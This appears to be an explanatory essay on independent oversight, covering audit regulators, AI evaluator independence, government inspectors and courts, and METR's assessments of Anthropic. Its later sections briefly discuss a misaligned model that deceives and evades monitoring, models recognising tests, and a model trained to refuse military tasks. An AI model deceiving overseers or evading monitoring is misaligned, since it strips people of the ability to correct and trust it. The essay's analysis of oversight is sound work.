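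George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that chance would produce such a fall about once in 14,000 times. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14% to 17%. In the meantime, the SEC had replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the board's budget. The new chair and his chief of staff used to work at EY, whose rate fell the most among the Big Four. Kramer asks whether they stayed out of decisions about EY.

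EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer admits that his suspicion is speculation, because the law keeps disputes over draft findings secret. His calculation rules out luck, but it can't distinguish better audits from softer inspections or from a change in which audits the inspectors picked. The firms could help settle this by showing their clients the draft reports, which the PCAOB permits. If audits have improved, we should also see companies correcting fewer published accounts over the next few years.

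### What Wirecard got past its auditor

Wirecard, a German payments company, admitted in June 2020 that €1.9 billion in its accounts probably didn't exist. EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. Germany already had an audit regulator, limits on consulting by auditors and rules on auditor rotation.

The missing money was supposedly in Asian bank accounts run by trustees. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from a trustee and from Wirecard instead of asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. That may be true, but auditors ask banks for confirmation because clients sometimes lie. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of companies such as banks and listed firms.

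People outside the normal audit did better. Financial Times journalists published evidence of false accounting in 2019, and Germany's financial regulator responded by filing a criminal complaint against two of them. Wirecard hired KPMG for a special investigation, and KPMG reported in April 2020 that it couldn't verify much of the company's business. EY then refused to approve the next set of accounts, which led to the company's collapse. Rules on fees and rotation can make an auditor more willing to report bad news, but they don't ensure that anyone checks with the bank. A Gujarat-style back-check, in which a second auditor repeated a sample of the confirmations, might have exposed the fraud years earlier.

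### Who pays AI evaluators

Most funding for evaluators of AI models comes from donations and AI companies. In September 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said at the time that pooled or government funding would be better. Any one client's fee is a small part of Accenture's income, which reduces the pressure to please that client. But Enron was also a small client for Andersen as a whole, so how much the particular team depends on the contract may also matter.

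Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should have expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It had also started giving a team from METR nearly the same access as its own employees. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use a significant amount of free computing on the companies' models. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports.

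An auditor that refuses the companies' money can still have personal ties to them. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR, which investigated the incident, said he joined after the investigation had ended, though this doesn't establish when talks about the appointment began. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

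In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman found similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 evaluation and research organisations. He describes people who moved between AI companies, evaluators and the charities that fund them. For example, the head of one member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. The forum has its own independence standard, but in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman objects that its employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The gap over job offers seems the most serious, because someone who hopes for a job at a company has a reason only to please it, while a former employee may feel either loyalty or resentment.

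Much of the money behind these organisations comes from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. Curi reports that critics have singled out some evaluators for their ties to both the movement and the AI companies. An evaluator who fears AI might exaggerate a danger, while one with friends at the company might play it down. A reassuring report from a worried evaluator is therefore more convincing than an alarming one, unless the evaluator favours a company that shares its views. The critics have interests too, since they include AI company executives and officials in a White House that would prefer the industry to police itself.

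### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

When Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in September that evaluators "such as METR" would work inside the company, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for such a role.

On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a building that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the accountants' rules. METR deserves credit for its candour, but while readers of the disclosure know to be careful, they can't learn from it how much a friendship changed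 a report.

The point about staff is plausible. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January that METR had 21 to 50 employees, and that only a few hundred people worldwide worked full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI. A team of that size can investigate particular questions but can't watch everything a large company does.

Gyges is most persuasive on authority. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The same would be true of an evaluator with no friends at the company. METR has some power, because Anthropic has agreed to publish its risk assessments and ending METR's access after a critical report would look bad, but publicity can't stop a release. METR itself once claimed less than Amodei's comparison suggests. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that it had not intended to claim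 to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

The argument for using METR anyway is that few other people could do the work. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. Suppose an expert with friends at the company finds 80% of its serious faults but leaves a quarter of those out of the report, while a stranger finds 30% and reports them all. The public learns of 60% of the faults from the expert and 30% from the stranger. The expert compares less well if the omitted faults include the most dangerous ones. It would be safer to use both, and to let the stranger examine the expert's notes and ask why each finding was included or left out.

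### Accreditation, pooled funding and an auditor of auditors

Existing commitments don't solve most of these problems. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further. It will make developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). But a company that commissions its own audit can still choose a lenient auditor unless other rules prevent it.

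There are several proposals for closing these gaps, and each deals with a different pressure.

| Proposal | What it would improve | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | Evaluators would have to show competence and disclose conflicts | The company could choose the most lenient accredited firm |
| Pooled funding | No evaluator would depend on one company's fee | The company could still control access |
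| Assignment by an outside body | Companies couldn't shop for leniency | There may be too few qualified evaluators to choose from |
| An auditor of auditors | Careless or dishonest evaluators could lose their licence | Politicians or the industry could weaken it |

Desai favours accreditation, disclosure of conflicts before work begins and independent review of assessors' work. She would benefit from such rules as chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments, though that doesn't make them a bad idea. A better reason for doubt is that Gujarat's auditors already had certificates. Accreditation can keep out people who don't know how to test a model, but it does little to stop competent auditors from being lenient to keep a client.

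Pooled funding could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, or payments from insurers or large customers. Brundage and colleagues list all of these but recommend none yet, because there is little evidence about which works. They think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise $10 million a year from a company with annual sales of $10 billion. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate reports, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But they have less reason to care about harm their policies don't cover, which may include the worst disasters.

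Brundage and colleagues recommend a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee auditors. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The researchers also want waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Several of the researchers work for evaluators, which would gain business if audits became common, although stricter inspection would make that business harder. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the new body would need secure funding and should publish any finding that its board removes from an inspector's draft, and explain why.

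The Gujarat results support combining these measures. An outside body could assign evaluators from an accredited list, pay them from a levy and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as evaluators of frontier AI do. The company would also have to guarantee access for the whole term. Otherwise it could still shut out an evaluator it had not chosen.

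## How inspectors, courts and parliaments check governments

An evaluator inside an AI company sees what the company has agreed to show. Oversight bodies, such as courts, parliamentary committees and inspectors, have legal power to examine an institution without its consent. Governments use these bodies to check both companies and their own agencies. Checking an agency is harder because the overseer and the agency may both answer to the same president or minister.

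### Powers that a hired auditor lacks

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. A court can fine or jail someone who ignores its subpoena, whereas an auditor whose client ignores a request can only complain in the report or resign. Lying under oath is a crime, so a sworn denial is more credible than a press statement. Some overseers are allowed to read classified files, and some inspectors can arrive without warning, so nobody has time to hide or fix problems first. Courts and regulators can also impose penalties or order an institution to stop an activity.

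Few bodies have all of these powers, and each has its own weak point.

| Body | How it establishes facts | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| US inspector general | Reads an agency's own files, including secret ones, and interviews its staff | It can only recommend changes, and often can't make former staff testify |
| Court | Hears both sides, compels evidence and tests witnesses by cross-examination | Someone has to sue, and judges may defer to the government on security |
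| Parliamentary committee | Summons officials and questions them, often in public | Ministers may refuse to answer, and the ruling party may control the committee |
| International inspectorate | Visits sites, takes samples and installs seals and cameras | The country can refuse entry, and other governments decide what happens next |

Secrecy can keep evidence from an overseer, or keep the overseer from telling anyone about it. With deference, the overseer sees the evidence but accepts the agency's judgement of it. Judges often defer on national security because they think officials know more about threats. That is reasonable for a forecast of what an enemy might do, but much less so for a question such as when an official wrote a memo.

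### Errors in surveillance applications

The FBI needs permission from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to tap the phone of a suspected foreign agent in the United States. The judges hear only the government's side, and the target can almost never challenge the evidence later. Since 2001, the FBI's "Woods Procedures" have required agents to keep a file with a document supporting every fact in an application.

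In 2016 and 2017, the court approved four applications to watch Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, later examined the applications. In *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz* (2019), he told senators that his team had reviewed more than a million documents, interviewed over 100 witnesses and found 17 significant errors and omissions. For example, the FBI didn't tell the court that Page had informed another US agency about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI also kept using reports from an informant, Christopher Steele, without disclosing that Steele's main source had given the FBI reasons to doubt them.

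Because the inspectors had access to original records, they discovered that an FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency. The lawyer pleaded guilty in 2020. An auditor who received only the altered copy would probably have believed it.

The FBI might have treated Page unfairly for political reasons, or its agents might have been careless with applications in general. Horowitz found no documentary or testimonial evidence that the agents who prepared the applications had deliberately misled the court, but he also found their explanations unsatisfactory. Studying the Page case further couldn't show which explanation was right, because nobody knew what an ordinary application looked like. If politics was the whole explanation, applications about other people should have been mostly sound.

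Horowitz's office therefore looked at 29 other applications from eight FBI offices. Horowitz (2020), in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*, reported that the FBI couldn't find the original Woods file for four of them. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or poorly supported facts, an average of about 20 per application. The FBI's own reviewers had been finding similar problems for years, even though they gave offices advance notice and time to gather documents. FBI headquarters had never analysed those findings together.

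The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) gives the final count. The Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications and judged four of them material. Another 209 statements lacked proper support in the Woods file, but the FBI later found support elsewhere.

The inspectors found problems in all 25 applications they reviewed, but they couldn't project that result to the rest because they had chosen the sample by judgement, to cover offices of different sizes and both terrorism and spying cases. If they had drawn the 25 at random, they could have said with 95% confidence that at least 89% of all such applications had problems. The missing files show how much a sample chosen by judgement can differ from a wider group. The FBI had lost 4 of the 29 files in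 the original sample, or 14%, but when it checked more than 7,000 applications, fewer than 3% had missing or incomplete files.

Even so, problems at all eight offices make it hard to believe that only the Page team was careless. The sample doesn't rule out political bias in the Page case, though. The inspectors checked whether documents supported what the FBI had written, but they didn't look for omissions, which were among the worst faults in the Page applications.

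Critics thought the inspectors made the errors sound too serious. An article in Lawfare called them mostly technical mistakes that hadn't affected any decision on surveillance. Gordon (2020) reported the Justice Department's conclusion that most were minor and none invalidated an authorization. Many were small, such as wrong dates. But the four material errors were in three applications, about one in ten of those sampled, and the department was judging its own work. In 30 cases, the department's lawyers found an error where FBI field staff had said there was none. One office dismissed as "subjective" an omission that the lawyers later classed as material.

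### Telephone records and the plots they stopped

In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", then added "not wittingly". Wyden, a member of the Senate's intelligence committee, knew from secret briefings that this was wrong but couldn't say so in public. Three months later, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said.

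Officials then defended the programme by citing its results. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told a House committee in June that surveillance had helped prevent more than 50 potential terrorist events. That figure covered both the phone records programme and a separate one that collected foreigners' emails and other messages, and it was unclear what "helped" meant. In October, Alexander accepted under questioning from Senator Patrick Leahy that only 13 of the cases had any connection to the United States, and that the phone records had been important in only one or perhaps two.

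The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board then examined the claim with access to classified evidence. Medine (2014), who chaired the board, describes it in *Statement of David Medine* as an independent agency that weighs counterterrorism against privacy and civil liberties. The board reported on January 23, 2014, that it had not found "a single instance" involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. This test was stricter than Alexander's. For example, if the FBI already had a suspect's number from an informant, the phone records might "help" by confirming it without changing the investigation's outcome.

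Two of the board's five members opposed its recommendation to end the programme. They argued that the programme could be useful without stopping a plot, for instance by showing quickly that a foreign suspect had no contacts in the country. This is a fair point about its value, but it doesn't support the claim about dozens of plots.

The secret court had repeatedly approved the collection, relying on the government's description of it. In 2009, almost three years after the court's first order, the government told the judges that the NSA had been comparing new records each day with a list of 17,835 phone numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion the court had set. The court had no staff inside the NSA to notice this, so it depended on the government to report it.

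The board could not order anyone to end the programme, and a year after its report the government had still not carried out its first recommendation (Common Dreams, 2015). Congress banned the bulk collection in June 2015. Snowden's leak had made the subject public, and officials with classified access then tested the government's defence. Both steps were needed, because the leaked documents didn't show how each investigation had gone, and without the leak the board might never have reported publicly on a secret programme.

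### Weapons inspections in Iraq

Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden a biological weapons programme from United Nations inspectors until 1995. On November 8, 2002, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm. Iraq had to make a full and accurate declaration of its weapons programmes within 30 days and give inspectors immediate access to any site. The resolution put the burden of proof on Iraq. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the council that access to sites wasn't enough and that Iraq had to supply evidence.

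Some countries have met such a demand. South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and gave inspectors its production records and access to its staff. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its banned weapons in 1991, but it had few records to prove how many. It had declared making about 8,500 litres of anthrax, for example, but inspectors couldn't confirm how much it had made or destroyed.

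Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites between November 2002 and March 2003. They found no stockpiles, but they did find a few empty chemical warheads, and missiles that flew further than the UN allowed. Iraq began to destroy the missiles under their supervision. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His experts also showed that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries. On the missing anthrax and other weapons, Blix said that one "must not jump to the conclusion that they exist", but that he couldn't rule it out.

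France and Germany thought the inspections were working and should continue, but US officials thought the opposite. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, said in January 2003 that the lack of new evidence could itself be evidence that Iraq was not cooperating.

An empty search, like a clean audit report, should have lowered confidence that there was anything to find. Even if the weapons were so well hidden that inspectors had only a 20% chance of finding any, a government that had been 90% sure they existed should have become 88% sure after an empty search. Rumsfeld's argument might have shown that Iraq was being unhelpful, but it couldn't make the weapons more likely. Blix's teams had visited sites that intelligence agencies recommended, and he later said that none of those tips had led to weapons of mass destruction. Finding nothing at the sites the accusers considered most promising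 deserved more weight than finding nothing in random buildings.

The United States and its allies invaded on March 20. Afterwards the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than 1,000 people, searched the country, read captured documents and questioned prisoners, including Saddam Hussein. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Saddam had hoped to rebuild some weapons once sanctions ended, and he had kept his enemies unsure about what weapons he had, partly to deter Iran.

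Iraq had lied before, so it was reasonable to suspect it. But it was a mistake to treat its failure to prove that it had disarmed as proof that it hadn't. Because Iraq bore the burden of proof, that failure could justify continued sanctions or inspections, but it couldn't show whether any anthrax was left.

### How inspectors keep track of plutonium

The missing anthrax was hard to account for because nobody independent had measured it at the time. Nuclear safeguards are meant to prevent this problem by keeping accounts from the start. Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them, and they declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors compare the declarations with the plants' records, then count, weigh and sample the material. Between visits, they rely on cameras and seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

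At the end of each accounting period, the inspectors calculate how much is missing:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 400 kg, it should have 300 kg left. If inspectors measure 297 kg, then 3 kg is unaccounted for. That could be theft, but it could also be measurement error or plutonium stuck in the pipes.

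The IAEA's detection goals help it decide how much error it can accept. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly enough that someone might be able to make a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of that much within about a month if the plutonium has already been separated from spent fuel, because a country could then turn it into a weapon quickly. It allows three months for plutonium still in spent fuel.

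Suppose inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting an 8 kg loss and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If their errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of the final figure can be at most about 2.7 kg, which is achievable at a small plant. But a large reprocessing plant can handle 8,000 kg a year, so a 1% uncertainty would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at such plants have to measure more often and watch the material more closely, because they can't detect the loss of one bomb's worth from the yearly accounts.

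Inspectors can also find a country's accounts in order and still miss material it never declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked Iraq's declared material while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they were inspecting. The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. It also lets them take environmental samples, because tiny particles on a wall can reveal work missing from a plant's records.

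Discovering a false declaration may not be enough, because inspectors depend on governments to act on it. North Korea said in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but IAEA samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The IAEA reported this to the Security Council in 1993, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

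### Two courts and the Pentagon's case against Anthropic

American courts faced a different kind of security claim in 2026, when the government said a supplier might sabotage it. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms that banned the military from using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". The department did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

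Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27 in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On September 25, two of three judges on the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The laws in the two cases are similar, but the one in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the one in the D.C. case covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one.

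| Question | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic pose the kind of risk the law covers? | No, since the law concerns hidden sabotage and Anthropic had been open about its terms | Yes, since Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that might stop it working as the military needs |
| What did Claude's refusals of government tasks show? | In one case, a health agency had used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem | Anthropic's restrictions had stopped government work more than once |
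| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticizing it | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

Judge Lin compared the government's explanation with its own records. The only detailed justification was a four-page memo dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's order. The department's rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the memo. On March 4, after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

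The government also changed its account of the risk. In a March 17 statement, Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. Anthropic answered that it had no access to models running on the department's systems, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might deliver a sabotaged update. Lin found that this risk applied to many suppliers and that only the department's distrust set Anthropic apart.

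She still had to take some things on trust. Her description of what Anthropic can and can't do after delivery came largely from a sworn statement by one of its executives. The statement is fairly good evidence because the government had every reason to rebut it and didn't, but nobody independent of the two sides had checked the systems for her.

The D.C. Circuit relied more on Anthropic's own admissions about its product and on the department's judgement of the danger. The court's concern about built-in restrictions is serious, and Anthropic's lack of access doesn't resolve it, because training can make a model refuse a task even when its maker can no longer reach it. The department could measure this by giving Claude realistic military tasks and counting the refusals. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department already tests each new Claude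 model before use, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests wouldn't be enough.

The majority also said that a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad had left the department uncertain about relying on the model. In Lin's less alarming account, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use in a conversation with another supplier, but the company took no action, and its chief executive told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection.

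Because the laws differ, both courts could be right about whether Anthropic met the definition of a risk. Their views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit attributed the exclusion to the contract dispute, and a buyer can reasonably refuse a supplier's terms. But Michael's memo also listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason, so on the evidence in the California case, the dispute was not the government's only motive.

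Deference to the government seems to explain part of the difference. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it was reluctant to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the two judges who later formed the majority questioned at the May hearing whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all. Lin also accepted that the government deserved deference on security, but thought it first had to offer some reason to expect sabotage.

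On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A rehearing could change how the court reads the law, but the judges would still rely mostly on documents from the two sides.

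### When governments remove their overseers

All these bodies depend on governments to leave them in place. On January 24, 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one evening. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because the president could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later.

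The dismissals don't prove that Trump was hiding anything, since new presidents may want their own people. The timing of a later dismissal was more suspicious. In February 2025, the White House fired the inspector general of USAID, the foreign aid agency, a day after his office published a report on the harm done by the administration's cuts and funding freeze. Even if the two events were unrelated, other inspectors could reasonably conclude that they might lose their jobs for criticizing the government they work for, much as an auditor might lose a client.

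Trump also removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025. That left one member, two short of a quorum, so the board could no longer issue reports like the one on phone records. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in May, but an appeals court soon suspended the ruling. The European Commission had cited the board's work when it allowed companies to send Europeans' personal data to the United States, so Europeans were relying on the board too.

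A government can also weaken overseers without firing them, by withholding money. In October 2025, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that supports the inspectors general, and the website where they publish their reports went offline for a time, leaving the public without access to the findings.

Some countries protect at least one overseer better. The head of Britain's National Audit Office, which audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term and can be removed by the monarch only if both houses of Parliament ask. The head of the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, has a 15-year term and can't be removed by the president alone. These rules make it harder to remove an auditor over one critical report, although a government can still ignore the findings. They protect auditors less if the president's or prime minister's party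 controls the legislature and wants the auditor gone.

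## What outside evaluators have been able to establish about AI companies

Evaluators of AI companies lack the legal powers of a court or an inspector, and until 2026 most saw little more than an ordinary customer does. That year several companies gave outsiders much more access. METR's work on Anthropic is the most revealing case, because METR published both a review based on the company's own report and an assessment based on weeks of access to its internal data.

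### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six American companies signed an AI safety accord formally named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the accord's four voluntary steps include "robust internal controls" and an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls work. Each company's board is also supposed to set up a committee to evaluate the internal and external auditors' reports.

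Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later. For now, a company that ignores them faces no penalty, and the accord still doesn't include the definition of independence that Desai found missing.

It had no deadlines either until December 3, when the six companies met a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) puts the dates for control standards and board reviews in January.

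That order is awkward because the auditors may start work before there are standards for the companies' controls. In the meantime, they could audit each company against its published safety framework, though the company wrote that too and can change it.

The task force will easily be able to check whether a company has met the December deadline, because the company can name its auditor and show the contract. But the contract could give the auditor only three weeks and a few documents. To judge whether the audit is likely to be any good, the task force would have to ask what the auditor may see and who decides what gets published.

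### What evaluators may see and publish

On October 15, Anthropic announced that a METR team would work as embedded evaluators, outside assessors with nearly the same access as the company's own staff. It gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information.

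Anthropic says it can't share everything with the public because some details would help people misuse its models, and other details, such as how it trains them, are commercially sensitive. Evaluators are supposed to study this material and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. Besides METR, SecureBio and Accenture, Anthropic was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

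A company's right to veto a review does a different kind of damage from a right to redact it. Suppose evaluators complete 100 reviews, 70 favourable and 30 critical. If companies veto half of the critical ones, the public sees 85 reviews, and 82% of them are favourable instead of 70%. Outsiders cannot correct for this without knowing how many reviews were vetoed. If companies can only redact, the public sees all 100 reviews and the true share of critical ones, but readers may be unable to judge whether a particular evaluator was too harsh or too lenient.

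Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. If a second evaluator separately ran the same test inside a company and got the same result as the first, readers could have some confidence in it even if neither could publish the details. Solaiman has an interest in the matter because Hugging Face may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, but the point is sound.

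OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November, but people dispute whether these meet an earlier pledge by Sam Altman. Judging this requires comparing the pledge with how long each assessor may stay, what it may see and whether it may publish without permission. OpenAI could resolve much of the dispute by publishing those terms. The number of assessors is not enough to go on, because four organisations that each tested a finished model for three weeks would probably learn less about how OpenAI runs its internal models than one team working in the building for a year.

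### A review based on the company's own report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section of more than 60 pages on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers didn't intend. It makes its case in eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm if the company was wrong about some of this.

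Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. They published it on October 20, five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but they had started under older terms. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it.

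Anthropic made no redactions. The reviewers made small changes after the company's feedback, but say they didn't change any of their conclusions during its check before publication. This disclosure is useful because a reader who knew only about the veto might reasonably have assumed that Anthropic had used it.

Reviewers who have only a report can still find serious faults in its reasoning. Suppose a company puts the chance of a hidden flaw in a model at 5% and the chance that its monitoring would miss the resulting behaviour at 20%. It can't simply multiply the two to get a risk of 1%, because a flaw that makes a model deceptive may also help it evade monitoring. If the monitoring always missed that kind of flaw, the risk would be 5%. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes a related worry, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

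The same reader can't tell whether the 20% is right, because that depends on what the monitoring caught and missed. If the company left out a week in which the monitoring failed, someone reviewing the report would miss it too. Anthropic's report also includes a review of the argument, written by its own model, Claude. That review might also catch errors of logic, but it is still a self-report because the company trains and runs Claude.

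### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, drew on far more than a report to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work on new AI. This speedup matters for safety because better models could help build still better ones, leaving people less time to find and fix problems.

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment beyond free use of AI models, mostly for analysing data.

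METR called its access to Anthropic's internal research data "unprecedented" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The data covered the main stages of training, the computing power used for each area of work, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model. METR also saw staffing figures and employee surveys. But it didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It therefore depended heavily on records the company had produced.

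This was closest to the second of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels, so it was better suited to finding honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to tasks with a clear right answer or a clear measure of success. METR said it was highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

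The main public evidence is AECI, an index that combines scores on many tests into one scale. It is Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. METR measured how fast the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 and compared that with the earlier rate.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent rate of improvement, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |
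| Main analysis of the index | 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | Between 1.1 and 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |

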